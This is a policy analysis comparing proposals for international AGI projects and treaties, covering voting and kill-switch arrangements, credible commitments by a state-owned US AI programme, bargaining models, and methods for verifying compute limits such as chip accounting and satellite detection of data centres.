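Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat to AI in unusual detail, though its author calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Nine founding countries would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would ban frontier training outside the project. Private companies would do the work under contract. The first treaty would expire in 2045 or five years after the project built AGI, whichever came first.

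Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which American allies helped to pay for and build while Washington stayed in charge. He considers a project shared with China "neither feasible nor desirable", because frontier AI has too much military value and Chinese participants might steal it. The first column below shows how a joint US–China project might look if the two countries followed the logic of 1946 and insisted on equality.

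| | Equal US–China project (an illustration) | Belfield's allied partnership | Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China as founders; others may join | The United States, democratic allies including Taiwan, and companies | The United States, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands; others, including China, may join later |
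| Voting | Each founder has a veto | Washington decides after consulting the others, who can leave | The United States has 52%; major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders |
| Site | Matching data centres in both countries | The United States | Half the capacity in the United States, half in the other founding countries |
| Custody of the models | Either a full copy in each country, or a lock that needs both countries' keys | US security agencies guard them; licensed bodies in member countries may receive copies | Each founder holds part of the encrypted model, and six must agree to unlock it |
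| Benefits | Equal access and equal shares of revenue | Access for all members, with the United States first | Returns on investment, plus a tenth of the equity for countries that stop frontier training |

### A dispute over military use

Suppose Forethought's project exists, and the Pentagon wants to use its newest model to find weaknesses in Chinese military networks. Deployment counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States holds 52% and the eight other founders hold 15% between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just enough to pass the proposal. If Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand refuse, only five of the nine founders are in favour, and the proposal fails.

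No ally can veto the plan alone, but any four can do so together. The United States can veto any other member's plan alone, because the other members combined have only 48% of the votes.

If the president decided to go ahead anyway, federal agents could enter the American data centres the same day. They could not use the stored copies of the model without the agreement of six founders. But a model that is answering customers' questions is already unlocked, and the agents could try giving it different work. Splitting the key would prevent this only if the hardware also restricted which jobs the model could run.

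The allies would then use their kill switches, which the leaders of every founding country would have. A switch that cut the power or sent a command over the network would only briefly stop whoever controlled the building. Belfield describes a stronger version, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving signed approval from another party. Even that would probably only delay the government, because American companies design most of these chips and the contractors' staff would know how the model had been trained. With the data centres and enough of those people, the government could remove the controls or train a replacement model.

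The other eight founders could respond, since any six of them could unlock the model without the United States and run it on their half of the machines. The consultants of 1946 relied on a similar balance. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would face others able to do the same. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against a host country's army, and thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They also wanted to keep stocks small and denatured where possible.

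This protection would be weaker for AI. The consultants estimated that a country seizing fuel from one of their safer power reactors might need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs, but a country that seized a model could use it immediately. The United States could also add its many commercial data centres to its half of the project. If the seized model could speed up AI research, a small advantage in computing power might grow before the allies had agreed on a response.

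The same dispute would end quickly in Belfield's partnership. The United States would make the decision, and it would not need to seize the machines because it would already host and guard them. Its allies could protest, leave, or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, which might slow the next model but would not take away the current one.

An equal US–China project would be hardest to seize if neither country could run the model without the other's key. Suppose China wants help planning a blockade of Taiwan and the United States vetoes it. Chinese troops could seize the data centres in China, but they could not run the model without the American key. But either government could also stop the model everywhere, so each would be giving its main rival the power to shut down services that its hospitals, banks and ministries had come to depend on. The International Space Station involves a milder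 form of this dependence, since Russian equipment helps keep it in orbit and American solar panels supply much of its power. That partnership survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but neither country's economy depends on the station.

The partners could avoid that risk by keeping a complete copy of the model in each country. But then either partner could leave with a working model and everything its engineers had learned from the other side. If the partnership broke down, the joint project would become two national ones, and at least one of them would be closer to the frontier than it would have been alone.

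### How an alliance without China would look from Beijing

Belfield argues that an allied project would worry China less than a purely American one. A president could not easily persuade several governments and companies to support a surprise attack without anyone finding out. The partners would also have to tell one another when they planned a large training run and what their safety tests had found, and they could pass edited versions of these reports to Beijing. He ranks the allied project as more peaceful and less adversarial than either a private or a national one, though he considers it the least feasible of the three.

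Including allies would reassure Beijing only if it believed they would restrain Washington. In Belfield's version, the allies have no vote, so they could restrain it only by objecting, leaking or leaving. Forethought's version gives them the power to block decisions, but all the founding countries are close security partners of the United States, and Chinese leaders might expect them to follow Washington in a crisis over Taiwan.

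Allies would also make the project stronger. Both authors want it to have a clear lead over any competitor. Suppose Beijing thought an American national project had a 30% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and that Washington would then use it against China with a probability of 20%. The overall danger would be

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

If allied money, talent and chips raised the chance of a decisive lead to 50%, while allied objections halved the chance of misuse, the danger would be

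0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05

This is hardly an improvement. If the allies reduced the chance of misuse only to 15%, the danger would rise to 0.075, and China would have more reason to fear the alliance than to fear the United States acting alone. An allied project would reassure China only if the allies' restraint on the United States reduced the danger by more than their added capabilities increased it.

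The terms for outsiders would also affect how Beijing saw the project. Belfield proposes selling the most advanced chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, which would extend the present export controls. He accepts that China might feel threatened. Including Taiwan as a partner would add to that threat, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Countries that agreed to stop frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the models, some equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

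Joining later is a better offer for China than exclusion, but it would have to stop its own frontier training in return for a minority stake and a promise. Baruch made a similar demand when he asked the Soviet Union to accept controls before the United States gave up its bombs. Later members could buy at most 23% of the equity. If China bought all of that and also received its share of the equity reserved for cooperating countries, it would have about 24% of the votes, well short of the third needed to block a major decision. It would also have no kill switch and hold no part of the encrypted model, because both are reserved for founders.

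An allied project might have more to bargain with than Washington alone. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply essential chips or chipmaking equipment, so the partners could jointly offer China a reliable relaxation of export controls in exchange for limits on training. But they would have to agree on the offer, and under Forethought's rules four founders might be able to block it. Forethought lists as a disadvantage that an allied project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, because leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

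A founder's kill switch would probably reassure Beijing more than any number of shares, because China could stop the project if it saw preparations for an attack. For the same reason, Washington would find this the hardest concession to make. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder.

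## Can a government that owns its AI make promises its rival believes?

If China had no switch that could stop an American AI project, its leaders would have to rely on Washington's promises about how it would use the AI. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. Under the policy they call restraint, the United States would commit never to threaten another country's survival, even if its AI made that easy. It could still keep its lead in AI and use that lead for almost anything else.

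State ownership would both help and hurt a government's credibility. A government that owned its AI laboratories would have more ways to back up a promise, because it could write their rules, choose their staff and decide who used their systems. But it could also cancel those rules later, and no company could refuse.

### A promise that a stronger government has to keep

Patell and Guest see two main problems. One, which they call power shift, is that the United States would make the promise while other countries could still punish it for breaking its word, but might have to keep the promise after they no longer could. Chinese leaders could learn little from past American good behaviour, because fear of retaliation might explain it. A penalty of $100 billion might deter a president today but do little to deter one whose country AI had made several times richer.

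The other problem, type shift, is that a government's aims can change. An election may bring in people who never liked the promise, or the people who made it may want more once they have the power to get it. Presidents sometimes change course without gaining any new power. In July 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, who ran the US arms control agency, told President Carter that a ban on all nuclear tests was central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Six months later, as Burr recounts in *The Test Ban Challenge* (2010), Carter secretly offered the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping help with China's underground nuclear tests. State Department officials worried that the offer would undermine support for the ban.

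State ownership probably makes type shift worse, because a new president can replace the laboratories' managers as well as the government. When companies own the laboratories, the managers stay in place after an election changes the government.

Patell and Guest still think a promise could be useful. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. If so, a promise they only partly believed might be enough to make an attack seem not worth the risk. The promise might also need to last only until China caught up.

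### What a dishonest government would also pay

Attaching a cost to a promise can make it believable. Patell and Guest describe four kinds of cost, but most have the same weakness: someone who plans to break the promise will also accept the cost if he expects to gain more by cheating. A swindler, for example, may rent an expensive office to look like the owner of a sound business because he expects to steal more than the rent.

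A government ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its word. For example, a president could promise in public to respect China's sovereignty, and would lose face by going back on it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by refusing later deals, but a country that dominated the world might not need those deals. To restrain an aggressive government, the penalty has to exceed everything that government would expect to gain from domination.

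State ownership could add a little to this penalty. Congress could write the promise into the law that funds a state laboratory and forbid the laboratory to spend public money on certain kinds of attack. Officials who broke the promise would then also break American law. Congress has less of this kind of control over a profitable private company, which doesn't need public money to pay its staff.

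A sunk cost is one the government pays immediately, whatever it does later. Suppose a war would cost the United States 10, and domination is worth 30 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to convince China not to attack. An aggressive one would pay up to 40, because it would avoid the war and then get to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would, so China couldn't use the payment to tell which kind it faced. Buying the AI companies would be an enormous sunk cost, but it would not reassure anyone, because a government that planned to dominate would have the strongest reason to buy them.

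Instalment costs also fail to show a rival whether a government is aggressive or restrained. A government pays these costs over many years regardless of its conduct, as when it maintains a military base abroad to show that it will defend the host. A state laboratory could similarly assign researchers permanently to making its models follow published rules. But an aggressive government would pay their salaries as willingly as a restrained one, because every developer wants obedient models.

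Reducible costs are more promising. The government pays first and gets the money back if it behaves, like a tenant who leaves a deposit. If the deposit is worth more than the tenant would gain by wrecking the flat, he has a reason to look after it, even though the landlord can't tell from the deposit whether he is honest. In the example above, the deposit would have to be worth at least 30. If AI later made domination worth 90, a deposit of 30 would no longer be enough.

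It is also hard to decide when to return a cash deposit, since an aggressive government could wait for its money and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that never has to be returned. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. To escape the penalty, the United States would have to overpower the host and China at the same time, or already have enough chips at home.

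A state owner could place its own chips abroad without asking shareholders to accept the risk of losing them. But Washington could buy chips for this purpose and leave the laboratories private.

### Rules, staff and the power to refuse

Washington could also build the promise into its AI systems. Developers train their models to follow a model specification, a document that describes how the AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that the AI respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. The government could make every change to the specification public, limit who may use a version without the rule, and appoint officials with long records of restraint.

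An owner could do all of this by giving orders, while a regulator would first need a law.

The drawback is that the owner could reverse those orders just as quickly. A private developer can refuse to remove a rule, as Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. How much that power to refuse is worth depends on how many developers could do the work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a future president will want the sovereignty rule removed. If the state owns the only capable laboratory, the chance that the rule goes is also 30%. If a single private company has to agree, and it is as likely to refuse as to accept, the chance is 15%. If there are three such companies and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of them accepts is

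1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

and the overall chance rises to about 26%. State ownership therefore removes an important safeguard when one company is far ahead of the others, and a minor one when several are level.

A government could own an AI laboratory and still let an independent board veto changes to its AI systems' rules. The Bank of England is a precedent. The British government has owned it since 1946, but in 1997 handed decisions on interest rates to a committee, partly so that investors would stop expecting ministers to cut rates before elections. Investors' expectations of long-term inflation soon fell. However, British law lets the Treasury take back control of interest rates in extreme circumstances, and Congress would probably want the same exception for AI, even though China would care most about what happened in those circumstances.

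Congress could also act as a check, but existing law leaves large gaps. The Pentagon can develop its most sensitive weapons in programmes that it describes to only a handful of people in Congress. The president must normally report a covert operation to the intelligence committees before it starts, but can delay the report or limit it to eight congressional leaders. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An AI system might disable a country's defences in an afternoon without any soldiers taking part, which would fall outside that definition.

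Patell and Guest propose closing some of these gaps, for instance by banning the most secretive kind of programme for weapons developed with AI. They warn that such a ban might alarm China, which could take it as a sign that new weapons were coming. The gaps would matter more under state ownership, because the president would not need an outside supplier who might object or tell the press.

### Removing the option to attack

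China would not have to trust any future president if the United States could make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. American AI systems could, for example, lack the abilities needed to overpower another country, or have them but refuse to use them no matter who gave the order.

Nobody knows how to build either kind reliably. Users keep finding ways to get models to do things they were trained to refuse. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little extra training. A company can keep the weights and sell the government only the model's answers, but a government that owns the laboratory has the weights.

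A model with no knowledge of weapons could still help with general science that led to new weapons. It could also help build a successor without the same limits. To prevent that, each model would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked them. Developers could not then remove a limit, even if they found they had written it badly. China would also need to check the models it knew about and make sure there were no others.

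Another approach is to restrict the weapons. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which could fire only after an enemy attacked. Both countries would have an incentive to fool the system that detects attacks. A simpler rule would make missiles disable themselves on entering Chinese airspace. But those missiles couldn't retaliate against China either, and no president is likely to give up nuclear retaliation. Owning the AI laboratories would add little here, since the US government already owns its weapons.

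Harold Agnew, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in the 1970s, told Mulkin in *The View from San Diego* that he had helped persuade President Kennedy to fit American warheads with electronic locks, so that other countries couldn't use them if they seized them. The military fought the idea because it wanted full control, but Kennedy overruled it. This shows that a state owner can impose controls on its own staff. But the American government has the codes, so the locks don't constrain the government itself. To reassure China, Washington would need a lock on its AI that it could not open by itself.

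Patell and Guest also consider equipment that would punish the United States automatically, for example by cutting power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. They compare this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But other countries imposed those sanctions, while the power switch would be on American property. A false alarm could also cripple a country that had done nothing wrong, and a government that meant to cheat could build other data centres without the switch.

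### A long future helps enforcement and hurts bargaining

Political scientists used to argue that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each has more future benefits to lose by cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce, but pointed out that governments have to agree on terms first, and that a long future makes agreeing harder.

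His model of enforcement has a simple form when the two sides are equal. Suppose that a deal is worth v a year to each of them. A side that cheats gains g a year until the other notices, and the deal then collapses for good, which costs each side c a year. If leaders discount the future at a yearly rate r, they will keep the deal as long as the other side would notice cheating within a time

Δ ≤ (1/r) × ln((g + c)/(g − v))

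With a discount rate of 10%, v at 0.5 and c at 1, the deal can survive a delay of almost seven years in noticing a breach if cheating is worth 2 a year. The limit falls to about nine months if cheating is worth 20 a year, and to about eight weeks if it is worth 100. A lower discount rate lengthens all of these limits, which is why a long future helps the deal hold. Fearon also assumed that the victim could still retaliate after noticing the breach. If a few months of cheating in AI could bring a decisive advantage, retaliation might come too late.

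In the bargaining stage of Fearon's model, two deals are available. Each side prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none, so each waits for the other to give in. Delay hurts both sides, but the one that holds out gets better terms for as long as the deal lasts. In his example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, measured against having no deal, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the model's slowest outcome, they take a year on average to agree, with a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. If they discounted the future by only 5% a year, the average wait would be two years, and the chance of agreeing within the first year would fall to 39%. The wait is longer because leaders who care more about the distant future value better terms more and mind a year's delay less.

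These results depend partly on there being only two possible deals. When negotiators can compromise between the two, they may settle sooner, and Fearon acknowledged that the theory gives no clear answer once each side also has private information. He found some support in studies of trade and arms talks, where governments seemed to get stuck more often over who would back down than over fear of cheating. But he noted that governments rarely negotiate seriously unless they think they can enforce a deal, so those studies would miss many talks that fear of cheating had prevented.

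If state ownership made a deal more durable, because no company could sue or lobby its way out, it would also give each government more reason to hold out for better terms. Negotiators might argue far longer over a training ceiling they expected to last 20 years than over one they expected to last three. A long delay would be especially harmful in AI because the systems would keep improving during the talks.

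Tingley found that when one side expects to become weaker, greater concern for the future makes war more likely. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI would leave them in a weak position for decades, then the more they cared about the future, the stronger their reason to act early would be.

### The laboratories that argued against their owner

The resistance to Carter's proposed nuclear test ban suggests that buying out private AI shareholders would not end lobbying against a treaty. The government owned the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, though the University of California ran them, and the directors of both labs worked against the ban.

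Agnew said that he and Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, spent almost two hours with Carter in a meeting that Energy Secretary James Schlesinger had arranged. He told Mulkin that there was "no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around". As evidence, he cited how many enemies they had made on the other side.

Agnew may have exaggerated his own importance. Burr describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff and powerful members of Congress also opposed the ban, and how relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, also blamed doubts about Senate approval and vigorous lobbying against limits on the military. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* attributes the failure partly to strong opposition within the administration. The two directors were one cause among several, but most of this opposition came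 from people who worked for the government.

State ownership may even have made the directors more persuasive. By the time of the interview, Agnew ran General Atomic, a private reactor company, and he thought officials trusted him less because his firm had something to gain. He said people at the national laboratories had more credibility because everyone knew they would not profit personally. But their budgets and careers were still at stake, and a test ban threatened some of their most important work. A president might take a warning against a pause more seriously from the director of a state AI laboratory than from a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares.

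The directors also had knowledge that Carter could not easily get elsewhere. According to Kincade, the debate moved from whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating to whether American warheads would stay reliable without tests. The warhead designers were best able to answer that question, and they wanted to keep testing. A pause in AI would create a similar problem if officials asked whether older American systems could still defend the country's networks. If there were only one national laboratory, its researchers would have to advise on whether to restrain it. Several private developers would at least have reasons to challenge each other's claims.

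Even if everyone in the executive branch agrees, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. President Clinton signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996. *Senate Hearing 105-267* shows that witnesses on both sides still worried about the reliability of untested warheads the following year. The nuclear weapons laboratories gave the treaty lukewarm support at best, and the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. If all 100 senators voted on an AI treaty, it would need 67 votes, and government ownership of the AI laboratories would not give a president any of them. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so the treaty would almost certainly need support from both parties.

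A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but a later president can usually abandon them just as easily. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 without a comprehensive treaty in force. Opponents of the test ban had prevented the country from making a binding promise to stop.

### How a deal ends

Governments would be more willing to make a binding promise about AI if they knew how they could get out of it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty among NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. Members could raise the cap in stages or end the agreement. The treaties Finke surveyed, which included major nuclear, naval and environmental agreements, mostly explained how an unhappy member could leave. None set out conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose.

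Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that the treaty will work as planned, which would be worth 10 to it. It also sees a 30% chance that a country outside the treaty will catch up, which would cost it 30 if it had to keep to the limits. Joining would then be worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

and it would refuse. If it could leave early enough to reduce the loss to 5, joining would be worth

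0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5

and it would accept. But its rival would have the same right to leave, so each government would also have to consider the chance that the other would go at a bad moment.

Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax the limits. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments would be less likely to join the treaty if they thought outsiders might keep them bound against their will. The limits could also last until a single global project is created, but any country that had to take part could then keep the limits in place by staying out.

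Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap and the members would have to approve them. If the members couldn't agree by the end, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse. A member could also leave at any time because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the remaining members would have some time to respond if an outsider began one.

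By Fearon's reasoning, the initial terms of a five-year agreement should be easier to settle, because neither side would be fighting over an advantage that lasted for decades. But enforcement would weaken towards the end, when there was less future cooperation to lose. A government that wanted to race could also refuse every proposed condition and extension.

State ownership could make an exit clause more dangerous. A company that had to stop frontier training would probably move its researchers to other products, and would need time to bring them back. A government could pay its researchers to stay ready. The US government did something similar after the partial test ban of 1963, when Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs that he would keep the weapons laboratories strong and be ready to resume atmospheric tests. According to a Department of Defense summary of the Chiefs' papers, in July 1977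 they wanted more emphasis on such safeguards if Carter's test ban negotiations succeeded. If an American AI laboratory could restart on the day its notice expired, China would have only the four-month notice period to prepare. The treaty could require members to reassign their researchers or lock up their chips, but leaving would then take longer, and fewer governments would be willing to join.

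## Is state-owned AI easier or harder to verify?

Four months' notice of withdrawal protects China only if the United States gives it. A government that meant to cheat would stay in the treaty and train its model in secret. If cheating gave a large advantage, China might have only weeks to detect it, so its protection would depend heavily on what inspectors can see.

A state that owned its AI laboratories could order them to admit inspectors, without legal objections from a private company. But those laboratories might also hold secrets that no government would show to a rival.

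### How much inspection a state can bear

Governments hardly ever give each other's inspectors unlimited access, even though this would let them police almost any treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who visits an air base to look for banned missiles will also see how many aircraft can fly and where the fences are weak. If the inspecting state learns enough this way, it may do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. The inspected state can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

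They measure inspection by τ, the chance that the inspecting state will detect an attempt to cheat in a given period. Apart from a small discount for delay, the other state will keep its word as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within the period, G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the total the deal saves the two sides, and so the most one could offer the other for complying. The cheat loses this reward if inspectors catch it, and also if it succeeds, because everyone will then see the new weapon.

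Suppose the United States has promised not to train models above some ceiling, and China has to check one American data centre. A secret training run there has a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough in any period. The breakthrough would be worth 50, the attempt costs 0.4 and the deal saves 10. The expected gain from cheating, after subtracting the cost of the attempt, is 4.6. The United States would lose the deal's savings if the run succeeded or China detected it, so its expected loss is 1 + 9τ, where τ is the chance of detection. China therefore needs τ to be at least 0.4 to deter cheating.

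How much inspection Washington would accept depends on what else the inspectors would learn. Suppose China needs a level of inspection, τ, of at least 0.4 to agree to a deal. If the American data centre runs chatbots and office software, few of its secrets would help the Chinese armed forces, and Washington might accept a τ of up to 0.6. Any τ between 0.4 and 0.6 would then support a deal. But if the Pentagon moves weapons design into the data centre, Washington will accept no more than 0.2, and no level of inspection will satisfy both governments.

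The weapons work ended the deal, regardless of who owned the building. The Pentagon could do that work in a data centre rented from a private company, and a government could own one used only for weather forecasting. But a national project might also increase how much inspection China needed. If pooling the country's chips and researchers doubled the chance of a breakthrough to 20%, China would need a τ of 0.95, and the deal would fail even without any weapons work.

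Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Inspectors could watch everything, so China would learn of a breach at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. This holds only if keeping the deal hasn't slowed China's response, as it would if China had moved its AI researchers to other work.

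Iraq is an extreme example of the trade-off. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. The inspections never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where verifying limits would have required inspectors.

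Coe and Vaynman also compare two kinds of country. In one, civilian firms with no security role own and run the sites, and a free press reports on public affairs. In the other, the military owns and runs the sites, and the government controls the press. Inspections harm the second country more. The comparison bears on ownership but doesn't isolate its effect, because the two countries also differ in the work done at the sites and in their political systems. A national AI laboratory in the United States would fit neither case, since it would have a state owner and probably do some military work in a country with a free press.

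### Telling weapons work from other work

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. Almost all technology has both civilian and military applications. In the theory set out in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), the two most important factors are distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe have since applied their theory to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

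Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is present almost everywhere. Cyber tools are in the same position. Outsiders can usually tell a warship from a cargo ship, so they can check a limit on warships without learning much else. Military and civilian nuclear technology is harder to tell apart, but it has few uses, so an inspector who walks through a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks. The same AI model, however, might schedule deliveries for a supermarket and coordinate a swarm of drones. To find out which it was doing, inspectors would probably need its code, its training data and details of how people used it, which would expose both commercial and military secrets.

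A government that owned its country's AI laboratories could make military AI easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe point out that long-range missiles and space rockets were at first deployed in the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the armed forces had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while civilian agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. The government could similarly order weapons researchers at its laboratories to use separate chips on an isolated network. It would have to impose the same rule on private laboratories through contracts or law.

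A national project might well make AI harder to verify. Training one large model and adapting it for every department would be cheaper than training several. The government would also leave fewer traces when it put a model to military use. Reporters often hear about the contract when a company sells AI to the Pentagon, but a state laboratory could pass a model to the air force without a sale.

Ownership would probably increase integration within each site, because the best general model, the cyberweapons built from it and the people guarding them could all end up in the same place. The government could avoid this by giving the general model to a civilian agency with no weapons work. In the example above, Washington could then accept inspections up to 0.6 at the agency's data centres while keeping the weapons laboratory closed. The treaty would have to limit how many chips the closed laboratory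 could hold, and China would need a way to count them from outside.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe think limits on AI itself would be impossible to verify, so they propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable. Members would put verifiable watermarks in their military systems, run them on distinctive hardware, and make the systems' decisions easier to explain than a civilian chatbot's. Auditors would check for these features. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the same standards. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, or even jointly with China, because too many other countries and companies have significant capabilities.

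They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified goods, such as wood from well-managed forests. Governments can also do work that companies can't do for themselves. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, customs services provide border checks. Governments that buy a lot of AI could offer similar inducements.

A state laboratory would have less to gain from certification and less to lose from exclusion. State ownership would also undermine the chapter's assumption that major breakthroughs will stay visible because private companies lead the field and have strong economic reasons to publicise them. If a government bought the companies and classified their work, other members of the cartel would be slower to notice that it had moved ahead.

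The proposal has other weaknesses. A watermark identifies only the systems that the owner has chosen to mark, and an army could plan an attack with an ordinary civilian model. The cartel would also do nothing to stop a training run that was itself dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if secret leads were short and cheating brought limited gains. If AI offered a decisive advantage, they think the incentive to cheat could be too strong for any agreement. The cartel therefore suits a world in which the power shift is modest, where Beijing would also have less reason to fear state ownership.

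### Which checks are ready

Other researchers are more hopeful about checking AI directly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification and think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, but their RAND working paper had not yet gone through formal peer review.

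Inspectors have to check the AI work that a country declares and make sure that it isn't doing any more in secret. A country that cheats will choose whichever route is easiest to hide. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% in secret ones, it would cheat in the secret ones, so only a 20% chance of detection would deter it.

The table compares how the main checks would work on a company that sells its service and on a classified state programme.

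| Check | Readiness | Company that sells its service | Classified state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Good for tracing many owners, weaker for locations | Sales records and company documents help | Purchases may be secret, but factory counts still work |
| Satellite and power data | Useful now for large sites | Building permits and published plans help confirm a sighting | The state can withhold records and disguise sites |
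| Site inspection | Has precedents, but needs an agreement | The owner fears for trade secrets and may go to court | The owner can order access, but has military secrets to protect |
| Records of training runs | Still in development | Declared work includes valuable methods | Declared work may include weapons data |
| On-chip devices | Some security features exist; versions fit for a treaty do not | Customers may also want better security | The state must trust chips that a rival has helped to vet |
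| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start with little preparation | Staff can resign and have outside contacts | Staff may face prison for talking |

### Finding hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre has to be before inspectors can no longer find it. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which public information can link 15.7 million to an owner. Some of the rest probably belong to known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's survey of large data centres had located only 15% of all the chips.

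New chips are easier to track because few companies make them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced logic chips. Inspectors at its factories could count chips before a company or an army took delivery, so state ownership of the AI labs would make little difference. State ownership would matter more if the government also controlled the chip factory, as Beijing might with a domestic supplier.

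Satellites are good at finding data centres that use at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre that uses this much power needs far more cooling equipment than the buildings around it. One computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

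Ten thousand chips are enough to seriously undermine a strict treaty. Running at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would exceed the training ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in less than two and a half days. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a determined cheat might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

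Any well-resourced owner could try to hide a data centre, but a classified programme has advantages. A company that builds one usually needs local permits, outside investors and paying customers, all of which leave records. A government can put the machines on a military base and keep the records secret. Inspectors could look for a data centre's steady electricity demand, but they would need the power company's figures, and China's main grid operators are state-owned.

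*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten verification methods by how much help they need from the inspected country. Satellites need little or none, site visits need permission, and checks built into chips need rules about hardware. A rival worried about a secret state programme would therefore depend most on satellites and spies, which it could use without that state's cooperation.

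Private intermediaries can also act as a check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the international anti-money-laundering system as a model and finds that it works because money passes through banks. A cloud provider can similarly monitor a company that rents its chips, but a state programme with its own data centres has no such intermediary.

### Watching declared chips

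Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped, coded fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre, without disclosing the data itself. If inspectors later asked about a training run, the owner would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This would make it much harder to invent a harmless explanation for the run.

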